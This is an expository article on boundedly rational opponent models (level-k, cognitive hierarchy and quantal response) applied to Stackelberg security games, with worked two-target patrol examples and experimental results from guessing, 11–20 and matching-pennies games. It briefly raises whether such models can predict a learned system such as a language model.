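# Boundedly Rational Opponent Models: Level-k, Cognitive Hierarchy and Quantal Response, from Security Patrols to Learned Systems

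## Opponents between pure chance and perfect play

Boundedly rational opponent models describe mathematically how an adversary chooses when its choices are neither random nor perfect. They belong to behavioural game theory, which starts from how people actually play. The best known are level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response. At least one of them, quantal response, has been used outside the laboratory. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner that has scheduled patrols in the Port of Boston since 2011.

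Boundedly rational opponent models fall between two older ways of planning a defence. An engineer who braces a building against earthquakes treats the danger as chance, because the bracing does not affect when the ground shakes. A classical game theorist assumes an opponent who studies the defence and finds the best way around it. Burglars and smugglers mostly react to the guards, but imperfectly.

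An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows the difference between facing chance and facing an opponent who reasons. A traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% chance of death by falling rock, and one a 20% chance of death by cobra. If these are the only dangers, the traveller should take the safe bridge. But if a pursuer with a gun is waiting on the far bank and can cover only one bridge, the safe bridge becomes the obvious place for an ambush, and the pursuer can reproduce any argument for choosing another. The traveller can avoid being predicted this way by rolling a suitably weighted die to choose the bridge.

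Game theorists use the name Nature for a source of harm, such as rocks or cobras, whose behaviour does not depend on the defence. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares criteria for choosing well against such a player. Nature has no preferences or objectives, so nobody can count on it to act rationally (Szép and Forgó, 1985, *Games against nature*). In computer security, *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham) discusses designing for a machine that gives the most damaging wrong answers at the worst moment, because a hostile opponent controls the messages. It contrasts this machine with Murphy's computer, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes as suffering only random errors.

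### Payoffs, plans and replies

A payoff is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for one side. When the outcome depends on chance, the expected value is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. If a defender's payoff is −10 for losing a target and 0 for keeping it, and a guard protects the target three days in four, then an attacker who picks a day without knowing which days are guarded gives the defender an expected payoff of −2.5.

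A defender can fix one action in advance, or fix only the probabilities and draw each day's action at random. The second approach is called a randomised plan, or mixed strategy. It matters because guards are scarce. If a defender always posts the only guard at the same spot, anyone watching can learn which places are unguarded. The attacker's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given the defender's strategy.

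A Stackelberg security game puts these pieces together. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that commits to its output before its rival moves. In the security version the defender commits to a randomised plan. The attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities, though not where the guard will stand on the day, and then chooses a target. In the formulation of Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, what counts about a plan is the coverage it gives each target, meaning the probability that a guard protects it. With c for coverage, either side's expected payoff from an attack on a target is

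c × (payoff if guarded) + (1 − c) × (payoff if unguarded).

More coverage of a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The formula also assumes that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether it is guarded. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) count this simplification among the field's key assumptions in *Stackelberg Security Games*. The defender looks for the plan that leaves it best off after the attacker responds. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the usual convention is that the attacker picks the one the defender prefers, because a tiny shift in coverage can usually break the tie in the defender's favor.

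### Two targets and one guard

The smallest game that involves strategy has two targets and one guard. The defender loses 10 if the attacker hits target A unguarded, 4 if the attacker hits target B unguarded, and nothing if the target is guarded. The attacker gains what the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum. Let x be the coverage of A, meaning the fraction of time the guard spends there. The coverage of B is then 1 − x. The defender's expected loss is 10(1 − x) from an attack on A and 4x from an attack on B.

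Suppose Nature strikes each target half the time. The average loss is half of 10(1 − x) plus half of 4x, or 5 − 3x. This falls as x rises, so the guard should always stand at A (x = 1). The defender then loses 2 on average, all of it from strikes on B. Always guarding A remains the best choice as long as more than two in seven strikes fall on A.

A best responder compares 10(1 − x) with 4x and takes the larger. Raising x makes A less attractive and B more so, and the defender wants the larger of the two numbers to be as small as possible. That happens where they meet:

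10(1 − x) = 4x, so x = 10/14, or about 0.71.

The defender's expected loss is then 40/14, about 2.86, whichever target is attacked. This is the minimax defence, which minimises the defender's worst-case expected loss. The attacker would gain 3.2 by attacking B at x = 0.8, and 4 by attacking A at x = 0.6. Randomising reduces the loss considerably in this game, since the best fixed post for the guard is A, and an attacker who knows that takes 4 from B every time.

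The defender's best plan here is the same whether or not the attacker can see it. In many games it would differ, but in two-person zero-sum games the minimax plan, the Stackelberg plan and the Nash equilibrium plan (the one in which each side best-responds to the other) coincide. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that surveillance takes resources and undercover officers are hard to observe, so some attackers will act without knowing the plan. An attacker who cannot see x can strike A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, and will then gain 2.86 on average wherever the guard stands. Such an attacker mostly strikes the less valuable target because the guard is mostly at the more valuable one. The fugitive at the river likewise uses the riskier bridges more often than the safe one.

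### What a wrong assumption costs

Each plan does well against the opponent it was made for. The table gives the average loss when the defender guesses the opponent correctly and when it guesses wrong.

| Plan | Nature, striking each target half the time | Best responder |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A (x = 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Minimax defence (x = 10/14) | 2.86 | 2.86 |

A defender who plans for Nature but meets a best responder loses 4, which is 1.14 more than necessary, because the attacker hits B, which this plan never guards. A defender who plans for a best responder but meets Nature loses 0.86 more than necessary. The minimax plan has the same loss in both columns because it makes the expected loss from an attack equal at the two targets, so the result doesn't depend on how the target is chosen.

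In this game, a defender who is unsure which opponent it faces does best with x = 1 if the chance of facing the best responder is below 3/7, and with x = 10/14 (about 0.71) if it is above 3/7. Choosing an x between these values never helps. A plan such as x = 0.8 needs a different justification, for instance an attacker who responds only partly to coverage.

The two plans also differ in larger problems. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the problem of dividing a limited budget among many sites. They found that a defender should concentrate the budget on the sites where it does the most good when facing chance, but spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites when facing a strategic opponent. Neither answer matches the common practice of spending in proportion. The minimax plan above is proportional, 10 to 4, only because there are two targets. With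 a third target worth 4, the minimax coverages become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, whereas a proportional split would give 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9.

Analysts have made the mistake of treating attackers as chance events. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise a method that engineers developed for technical failures and US homeland security analysts later applied to terrorism. It multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the damage it would cause. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, where he expects a prepared defence, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work, and chooses the middle one. The ranking is now wrong because he responded to it, which an earthquake or tornado cannot do.

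Assuming that the attacker best responds is not enough to determine the best defence either, because his best response depends on what he knows. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between a plot with a 30% chance of success and another with a 60% chance. The defender can concentrate on one plot, which cuts the deaths if it succeeds from a million to 100,000, or split the defence, which cuts the deaths from either plot to 200,000. The attacker should choose the likelier plot, and the defender should concentrate on it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the likelier plot would work. There is a 40% chance he learns that it would fail and switches to the other. Splitting the defence then saves more lives in expectation (576,000) than concentrating it on the likelier plot (540,000).

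A wrong prediction can do even more harm when the attacker's gains don't mirror the defender's losses, as Korzhyk and colleagues say is the case in fielded applications. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. The Stackelberg plan covers the targets with probabilities 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66, which makes the attacker's expected payoff zero at each. Under the tie-breaking convention, he attacks the first target and the defender loses 0.5 on average. If he attacks the fourth instead, his expected payoff is the same, but the defender loses about 4.67. A defender unwilling to rely on the attacker choosing the first target could always guard the fourth and cover the third at least a third of the time, which caps the expected loss at 2. Whether that is better than the Stackelberg plan depends on how reliably the attacker does what the theory predicts.

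### Three ways to fall short of perfect play

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an economically rational player as one who can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and choose the action that brings the most-preferred outcome given what others do. An opponent can be weak in any of these abilities, and the weaknesses require different models.

Some opponents reason only a few steps ahead. An attacker who considers the prizes but not the guard always goes to A, so the guard loses nothing against him by setting x = 1. An attacker who thinks one step further expects a guard at A and goes to B. The traveller and the pursuer at the river could continue this reasoning forever, but people stop at some point, usually early. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe players by the number of steps they take.

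Other opponents understand the situation but still choose noisily, because of haste, poor information or some consideration the defender has left out. When x = 1, the defender loses 3.2 on average to an attacker who picks the worthless attack on A one time in five, compared with 4 to a perfect attacker. Quantal response models represent such opponents by making better actions more likely and worse ones less likely but still possible.

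An opponent may also lack stable aims. Its preference between targets A and B might change from day to day, or with details of the setting that don't affect the payoffs. Level-k and quantal response are little help here, because both assume a fixed set of payoffs and describe how well the opponent pursues them. Unstable aims can also be hard to detect. An attacker whose aims shift might strike A as often under the current coverage as one who has stable aims but makes errors in pursuing them, yet the two might react quite differently when the defender changes that coverage.

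The minimax defence uses only the defender's own losses, so in the two-target game it holds the expected loss to 2.86 whatever the attacker wants and however badly the attacker reasons. A defender who wants to do better has to predict something about the attacker and risks being wrong.

That risk is hard to judge when the opponent is a learned system, a program such as a large language model whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Its strategic competence (how well it predicts others and finds good replies) and its goal coherence (how far its choices across situations fit one stable set of preferences) are both uncertain. The question is whether models built to predict human attackers can predict such a system well enough to justify giving up the minimax guarantee.

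## Modelling how many steps ahead an opponent thinks: level-k and cognitive hierarchy

An attacker who cannot see the guard's schedule has to guess where the guard will be, and it helps to consider how the defender thinks. Level-k models classify players by how many steps of this reasoning they take. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as picking at random, without considering the other side. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and a level-k player to level k − 1. The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed the idea in 1994 and 1995, and Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, applied it to the guessing game, which became the most studied game in this literature.

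In the level-k model, players above level 0 correctly calculate their best response to what they expect others to do, but they wrongly assume that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. To make predictions, a modeller must specify what level-0 players do and what share of the population is at each level.

The model is most useful for predicting the behaviour of attackers who have not observed the defence, because an attacker who knows the coverage of each target can work out a best response without reasoning about how the defender chose that coverage.

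### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In Nagel's game, each member of a group names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to a fixed multiple p of the group's average. If p = 2/3, no number above 66.7 makes sense, because the average can't exceed 100. If everyone sees this, no number above 44.4 makes sense either. Repeating the argument indefinitely leaves only 0, the game's unique Nash equilibrium.

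Level-k reasoning starts lower and stops sooner. If level-0 players pick at random, their guesses average 50. Level 1 therefore guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. Level 2 guesses two-thirds of that, or 22.2, level 3 guesses 14.8 and level 4 guesses 9.9. In general level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 only as k grows without limit. (These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.)

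Nagel ran the game in a classroom with groups of 15 to 18 people. 67 people played with p = 2/3, 48 with p = 1/2 and 51 with p = 4/3. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) per round, and saw everyone's numbers after each round. With p = 2/3, the first-round guesses averaged 36.7, and nobody chose 0. With p = 1/2, the average fell to 27, so people were responding to the rules. In both cases, almost half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps. The winning number for p = 2/3 would have been about 25, much nearer to the level-2 guess than to the equilibrium.

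Guesses fell over the four rounds, with medians in the p = 2/3 groups starting between 28 and 35 and ending between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that people had learned to think further ahead. The most common choice stayed at about two steps throughout, measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50. The changes were better described by a simpler rule, in which people who had guessed too high cut further below the last average next time and people who had guessed too low cut less. About 73% of the adjustments followed this rule. An opponent's play can therefore move towards equilibrium without the opponent reasoning more deeply.

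### Opponents who expect a mixture of levels

A level-4 player in the level-k model believes that everyone else is at level 3, although hardly anyone is. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave players a more accurate belief. In their model a level-k player still assumes that nobody else thinks as far. But the player knows the relative numbers at each lower level and best-responds to that mixture. The share of the population at level k follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula with a single parameter:

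f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. The share of people at level k is τ/k times the share at level k−1, and this ratio shrinks as k rises. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory, since each further step requires all the earlier calculations and one more, so fewer people take it.

If τ is 1.5, level-1 players are 1.5 times as common as level-0 players, so a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the guessing game, this player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. In the level-k model, the same player guesses 22.2.

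| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

As the levels rise, level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, while cognitive hierarchy guesses settle near 22.3, the best guess against this whole population, whose average is about 33.5. Thinking more steps ahead makes a player's beliefs more accurate in the cognitive hierarchy model, but less accurate in the level-k model beyond a certain point.

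Camerer and colleagues estimated τ in 24 sets of guessing-game data. The median was 1.30 and the mean 1.61, but the estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9. The estimate was 1.0 for chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.7 for game theorists, and close to 0 for community college students playing in groups of two or three. Across 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the median was 1.55, and half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default for games nobody has studied. When they fitted τ on all but one of their data sets and predicted the one left out, their predictions were only slightly less accurate.

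A forecast is useful to a defender insofar as it improves the defender's action. Camerer and colleagues also measured this benefit. They calculated how much more a player would have earned than the subjects did by best-responding to a model's forecast, as a share of the gain from knowing everyone's choice frequencies exactly. Across five data sets, this share was between 17% and 71% for the cognitive hierarchy and between −4% and 39% for Nash equilibrium. One of the five consists of 22 games whose equilibria require randomising, as a guard's problem does. In those games the share was 35% for the cognitive hierarchy and −4% for equilibrium, even though the cognitive hierarchy matched people's choices only slightly better.

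The model also failed in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of thinking steps leads to. The best-fitting τ in those games was 0, which means that everyone chooses at random. The model also does poorly when only two people play the guessing game. The lower number then always wins, so everyone above level 0 should choose 0, but far fewer people do.

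### The 11–20 game

A low guess in Nagel's game may come from level-k reasoning, from ruling out bad numbers one after another, or from knowing the equilibrium. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game in which a choice has fewer possible explanations. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

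The obvious request for someone who isn't thinking about the other player is 20. A level-1 player undercuts it with 19, a level-2 player with 18 and a level-3 player with 17. These choices remain best under a range of beliefs about the other player. A level-1 player should also choose 19 if level-0 players pick at random, and 18 is the best request for anyone who believes that more than 52.5% of the others will say 19. The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, so players can't choose a request by recognising one.

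Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. They gave two variants to other students. In the "cycle" version, a request of 20 also wins the bonus if the other player says 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the "costless" version, every number below 20 pays the same 17 shekels before any bonus, so a further step of reasoning costs no money. The table gives the percentage of students choosing each number and the equilibrium prediction for the basic game.

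| Number chosen | Equilibrium | Basic (108 people) | Cycle (72) | Costless (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 0) | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| 19 (level 1) | 10 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 18 (level 2) | 15 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 17 (level 3) | 20 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 16 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 to 14 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 8 |

In the basic game, 74% of students chose 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. In written explanations afterwards, nearly all those who chose 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, as did 77% of those who chose 17. Most who chose lower numbers said they had guessed, and only one described 16 as a fourth step. The costless version rules out the cost of each step as the reason people stop at three. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that people stop because they don't expect others to go further, and connect this to the trouble most people have with sentences like "A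 thinks that B thinks that A thinks that B thinks that A is doing something". Language models may not have this limit.

Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found similarly shallow reasoning even when people played repeatedly. Time pressure moved choices closer to equilibrium, perhaps by coincidence, so a hurried player may look more sophisticated than a careful one without reasoning further ahead.

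### Choosing the anchor, the depth and the mixture

The predictions for every higher level depend on what level 0 is assumed to do. In the 11–20 game, most reasonable assumptions about level 0 lead to the same level-1 choice, but in security problems the assumption matters more. In the earlier game with one guard and two targets, the defender loses 10 from an unguarded strike at A and 4 from one at B. Suppose the attacker cannot see the guard, and both sides follow the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5.

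Level-0 players on both sides are assumed to pick a target at random. A level-1 attacker therefore expects the guard to be at A half the time, which gives A an expected value of 5 and B an expected value of 2, so he strikes A. Attackers at level 2 and above realise that most defenders guard A, so they strike B. Overall, about 45% of strikes fall on A. Always guarding A is the best defence when that share is above two in seven (about 29%), so it is best here.

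If level-0 players instead go for the biggest prize, level-0 attackers strike A and level-0 defenders guard it. Attackers at every higher level strike B. Only the level-0 attackers, 22% of the total, strike A. That is fewer than two in seven, so the defender should always guard B. This reverses the recommendation, although the payoffs and the average depth of reasoning are the same. If level-0 players actually choose at random, a defender who guards B loses about 4.5 per attack, compared with 2.2 for guarding A and 2.9 for the minimax defence.

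Data on behaviour may not settle how to define level 0, because modellers often infer it from the same choices they want to explain. Arad and Rubinstein describe an example from hide-and-seek games, which resemble guarding and attacking. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri estimated, under their assumptions about level 0, that many players reasoned three or four steps. Stefan Penczynski later studied the arguments players made and found that they had no common starting point and that few reasoned more than two steps from their own. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, say that tailoring level 0 to each setting without a general rule has the flavour of "doing theory with a dummy variable".

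The maximum level matters a lot in the level-k model, because one more step of reasoning can reverse the action. If level 0 chooses at random in the two-target game, level 1 strikes A, levels 2 and 3 strike B, and levels 4 and 5 strike A again. The maximum matters less in a cognitive hierarchy, where the high levels hold nearly the same beliefs and usually act alike. The evidence gives little reason to include high levels in either model, since Arad and Rubinstein could not reject a model without levels 4 and 5.

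A modeller can also assign every attacker the same level, which gives definite advice but leads to large errors. A defender sure of facing level 2 would always guard B and would lose 10 to every level-1 attacker. A mixture of levels is safer, and the Poisson formula seems adequate for describing it. Camerer and colleagues found that letting the share of every level up to 7 vary freely improved the fit by less than 1% in four of five data sets.

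### Does a person have a level?

If depth of reasoning were a stable trait, a defender could measure an attacker's level in one setting and use it in another. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) tested this by having the same people play two families of games, one of four undercutting games designed by the researchers and one of two-person guessing games. People's estimated levels in the two families were not correlated, and reasoning more deeply than another person in one family did not predict doing so in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other, and separate tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict them. The researchers had said beforehand that random-looking levels would mean either that people don't reason by repeated best responses, or that they do but to a depth that varies between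 games in ways that are hard to predict.

Goeree and colleagues found that the level-k model can fail even across games that are almost identical. They put the amounts from 11 to 20 in a row of boxes and awarded the bonus for choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. With the amounts in ascending order, this is Arad and Rubinstein's game, and their results replicated. They then rearranged the amounts but kept 20 on the far right. If reasoning starts from 20, a level-1 player should choose the box beside it, whatever that box contains. Many people instead looked for a high amount. When 19 was at the far left, a substantial fraction chose it, which would take nine steps of reasoning under the model.

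A simpler explanation is that players are gambling. Requesting 19 gives up one point for a chance at 20 more, which is sensible if other people's choices are scattered. In the original game, 19, 18 and 17 are the choices of the first three levels and also the three gambles that give up the fewest points. The small sacrifice can't fully explain these choices, however, because 70% of players still chose one of the three numbers in Arad and Rubinstein's costless version.

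Goeree and colleagues tested several models on games they had not used for fitting. On their scale, a model that predicts random choice scores 0% and one that reproduces the observed frequencies scores 100%. Four versions of level-k scored between 17% and 60% on players' choices. Players also reported how they expected others to choose, and all four versions scored below zero on these beliefs, which is worse than assuming that everyone expects random play. Models in which players make errors and expect others to make them scored about 80% on choices and 65% on beliefs.

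Beliefs are important evidence because players at different levels can take the same action. Attackers at levels 2 and 3 both strike B in the example above, so a record of strikes would not distinguish them. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) uses people's choices and stated beliefs together. Its data come from 394 students who played 25 repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting (betraying the other), but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The students chose one of ten strategies at the start of each repeated game. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy. A student who always defects might be at level 1 and expect others to choose at random, or at level 2 and expect others to defect, and only the student's beliefs distinguish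 the two cases.

Gill and Rosokha classified a student as level 1 or level 2 if both the student's belief and choice were close enough to what that level requires that the student gave up no more than about 11 or 12% of the available payoff.

| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Fits level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Fits level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

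The researchers picked the tolerance that put the most people in the first two rows, so under their method at most 35% of students in the first game and 40% in the last had one identifiable level. Some students did hold the assumed beliefs. Gill and Rosokha found that 187 of the 394 students began with roughly the even spread that level 1 requires, and 113 ended with it. But about a third fitted neither level.

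Gill and Rosokha's results also differ from earlier ones. Among students with a unique level, the chance of being at level 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first, whereas Nagel found no increase in depth of reasoning over four rounds. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test were also more likely to be at level 2, but Georganas and colleagues mostly found no such link. These differences may arise because Gill and Rosokha's students chose a plan for a whole repeated game and had far more practice.

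### Depth as a response to the situation

These models can still be defended as descriptions of populations. Someone who patrols against many smugglers needs to know the overall mix of levels more than any one smuggler's level, and Camerer and colleagues found that mix fairly regular across games. That regularity is less useful to someone who faces a single attacker. The results with the rearranged boxes are a problem in both cases, because the aggregate predictions failed there as well.

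Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, address the persistence problem by treating depth as an outcome. In their theory, people act as if they weigh the effort of another step of reasoning, which depends on their ability, against its benefit, which depends on the payoffs. The same person should therefore reason more steps ahead when more is at stake. Some of Camerer and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this prediction. τ roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4 per person, though only 14 people played for the larger amount.

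Alaoui and Penta also separate how far a person can think from how far that person expects the opponent to think. Someone who can think five steps ahead may still play at level 2 if the opponent seems to be at level 1. Such an attacker could switch targets after learning that the defender thinks more steps ahead than expected, even though the attacker's own ability hasn't changed. The theory explains why levels vary, but to predict an attacker's choice with it, one must know how much effort reasoning takes that attacker and what the attacker expects of the defender, as well as the payoffs.

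The Berlin School of Economics' *Reasoning About Bounded Reasoning* summarises a study in which Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler treat a player's level as a restriction on what that player believes about other players' levels. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy are both special cases of this approach. Stopping early can therefore be fully rational for someone who expects others to stop early. The approach clarifies which assumptions produce a prediction, but it does not show which beliefs a particular attacker holds.

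Knowing people's beliefs would not be enough to predict what they do, because people don't reliably act on their beliefs. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) report in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* that a substantial minority of players often fail to best-respond. In the first of Gill and Rosokha's games, only about a quarter of the students chose the exact best response to their own stated beliefs. Around half chose an action worth at least 95% as much as the best response, so many of the errors reduced the payoff only slightly.

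## Modelling noisy choice: quantal response

People often choose an action that is slightly worse than the best one, but rarely one that is much worse. Quantal response models build this pattern into the choice rule. The idea comes from mathematical psychology. When experimenters asked people which of two lights was brighter, the answers were nearly always right if the difference was large and close to guesswork if it was small. In a game, players compare the expected payoffs of actions instead of the brightness of lights.

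### The logit rule

The usual version is the logit rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). Here exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

P(action j) = exp(λ × payoff of j) / sum over all actions k of exp(λ × payoff of k)

The parameter λ is the player's precision. If λ is 0, every exponential equals 1 and the player picks each of the n actions with probability 1/n. As λ grows, the probability of picking the action with the highest payoff approaches 1, so in the limit the player best-responds. In between, each extra point of payoff multiplies an action's odds against another action by exp(λ).

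In the game with one guard and two targets, the guard spends a share x of the time at A. An attacker who sees this expects 10(1 − x) from striking A and 4x from striking B. The table shows how often such an attacker strikes A.

| Coverage of A | λ = 0 | λ = 0.35 | λ = 1 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 74% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.71 (minimax) | 50% | 50% | 50% | indifferent |
| 0.8 | 50% | 40% | 23% | 0% |
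| 1 | 50% | 20% | 2% | 0% |

An attacker with λ = 0.35 attacks A about one time in five even when A is fully guarded and the attack is worthless. The defender's best coverage against this attacker is about 0.8, which was never the best plan against chance, a best responder or any mixture of the two. The expected loss is 2.72, slightly less than the 2.86 of the minimax defence. Under the minimax defence the two targets are equally attractive, so the defender cannot learn λ from the attacker's choices.

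### Deriving the rule from errors in judging payoffs

The logit rule follows from a simple story about mistakes, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey set out in a primer, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018). Suppose a player misjudges the payoff of each action by a random amount, ε/λ, and then chooses the action that looks best. With two actions, the player chooses the first if

payoff 1 + ε₁/λ > payoff 2 + ε₂/λ, or equivalently ε₂ − ε₁ < λ × (payoff 1 − payoff 2).

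The probability of choosing action 1 is therefore the probability that the difference between the two errors falls below λ times the difference in payoffs. If the errors are independent and both follow the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, which falls below z with probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Substituting λ times the payoff difference for z gives the logit rule for two actions. Normally distributed errors give a similar curve, called probit.

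Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that the errors may represent miscalculation or motives that the modeller has left out. Both look like noise in a record of attacks, but the difference matters to a defender. A smuggler who miscalculates may improve with practice, while one who avoids a pier because a cousin works there will keep avoiding it.

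Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the formula's choice probabilities unchanged, but doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means little without the payoffs' units. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. An older rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce makes choice probabilities proportional to payoffs raised to a power, so only the ratios between payoffs matter. It has fitted better in experiments where the stakes varied from a few dollars to several hundred, but it needs positive payoffs.

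Another side effect is that the relative odds of attack on two targets never depend on what other targets are available. Suppose two targets are equally attractive to an attacker, so the rule assigns each half of the attacks. If a planner lists one of them as two adjacent piers, each as attractive as the whole, the rule assigns a third of the attacks to each of the three entries. The piers' combined share rises from a half to two-thirds, although nothing in the port has changed.

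### When everyone is noisy and knows it

An attacker who sees the coverage faces fixed expected payoffs, so the logit rule gives the attack probabilities directly. In a game where both sides choose at once, each side's expected payoffs depend on the other's probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that all players respond quantally and hold correct beliefs about each other's choice probabilities. The resulting quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that stays the same when every player responds quantally to it. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists and that, as the noise in the logit version disappears, its equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

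A game of matching pennies shows how noise on both sides changes the prediction. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 90 cents if both choose heads and 10 cents if both choose tails. The evader wins 10 cents if the choices differ. If the evader plays heads with probability h, the matcher's expected payoff, in units of 10 cents, is 9h from heads and 1 − h from tails.

In the Nash equilibrium, each player's probabilities keep the other indifferent. If the evader plays heads with probability h, the matcher is indifferent when 9h = 1 − h, so the evader plays heads 10% of the time. The evader's two winning outcomes pay the same, so the matcher plays heads half the time. The size of the matcher's larger prize therefore affects how the evader plays but not how the matcher does. Most people find that odd, and subjects don't behave that way.

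We can find the QRE at λ = 1 by first supposing that the evader flips a fair coin. Heads is then worth 4.5 to the matcher and tails 0.5, so the matcher plays heads 98% of the time. An evader who expects this plays heads only 28% of the time. That makes heads less attractive to the matcher, who reduces it to 85%, and the evader then increases heads to 33%. The replies settle at 89% heads for the matcher and 31% for the evader. Few games have an exact formula for the QRE, but a spreadsheet can do this calculation.

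| | Matcher plays heads | Evader plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| λ = 1 | 89% | 31% |
| λ = 3 | 80% | 15% |
| λ = 10 | 61% | 10% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 10% |
| Observed | 64% | 23% |

The observed figures are averages over six sessions of 12 people in an experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*. In every session the matchers played heads more than half the time (61% to 68%) and the evaders played it more than 10% of the time. When the big prize was 40 cents instead of 90, the matchers' average fell to 55%, though that average comes from two sessions that differed a good deal. QRE explains the direction of all these departures from Nash. A large prize makes a noisy matcher play heads more often, and a noisy evader does not fully exploit this tendency.

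The model does not fit the size of the departure well, because no single λ in the table comes close to both observed numbers. A value that puts the evader near 23% puts the matcher near 88%. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) found the same overprediction in earlier data and attributed it to risk aversion. In their model, a payoff of y is worth y^(1 − r) to the player, and they estimated r at 0.43 for this family of games. Nine units of money are then worth only about 3.5 times as much as one unit. With that change, a λ of 3.8 gives 64% heads for the matcher and 26% for the evader, close to what people did.

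An extra parameter nearly always improves a fit, so the better evidence for risk aversion is the similarity of the estimates of r across settings. Goeree and colleagues estimated r separately from three sets of matching-pennies games and got 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44. Some of the players also made a series of choices between lotteries, with no opponent, which gave an estimate of 0.31. The noise estimates were much less stable, differing by a factor of 15 between the same three sets of games, perhaps because the payment methods and subjects differed. A defender should therefore hesitate to apply a precision measured in one setting to another.

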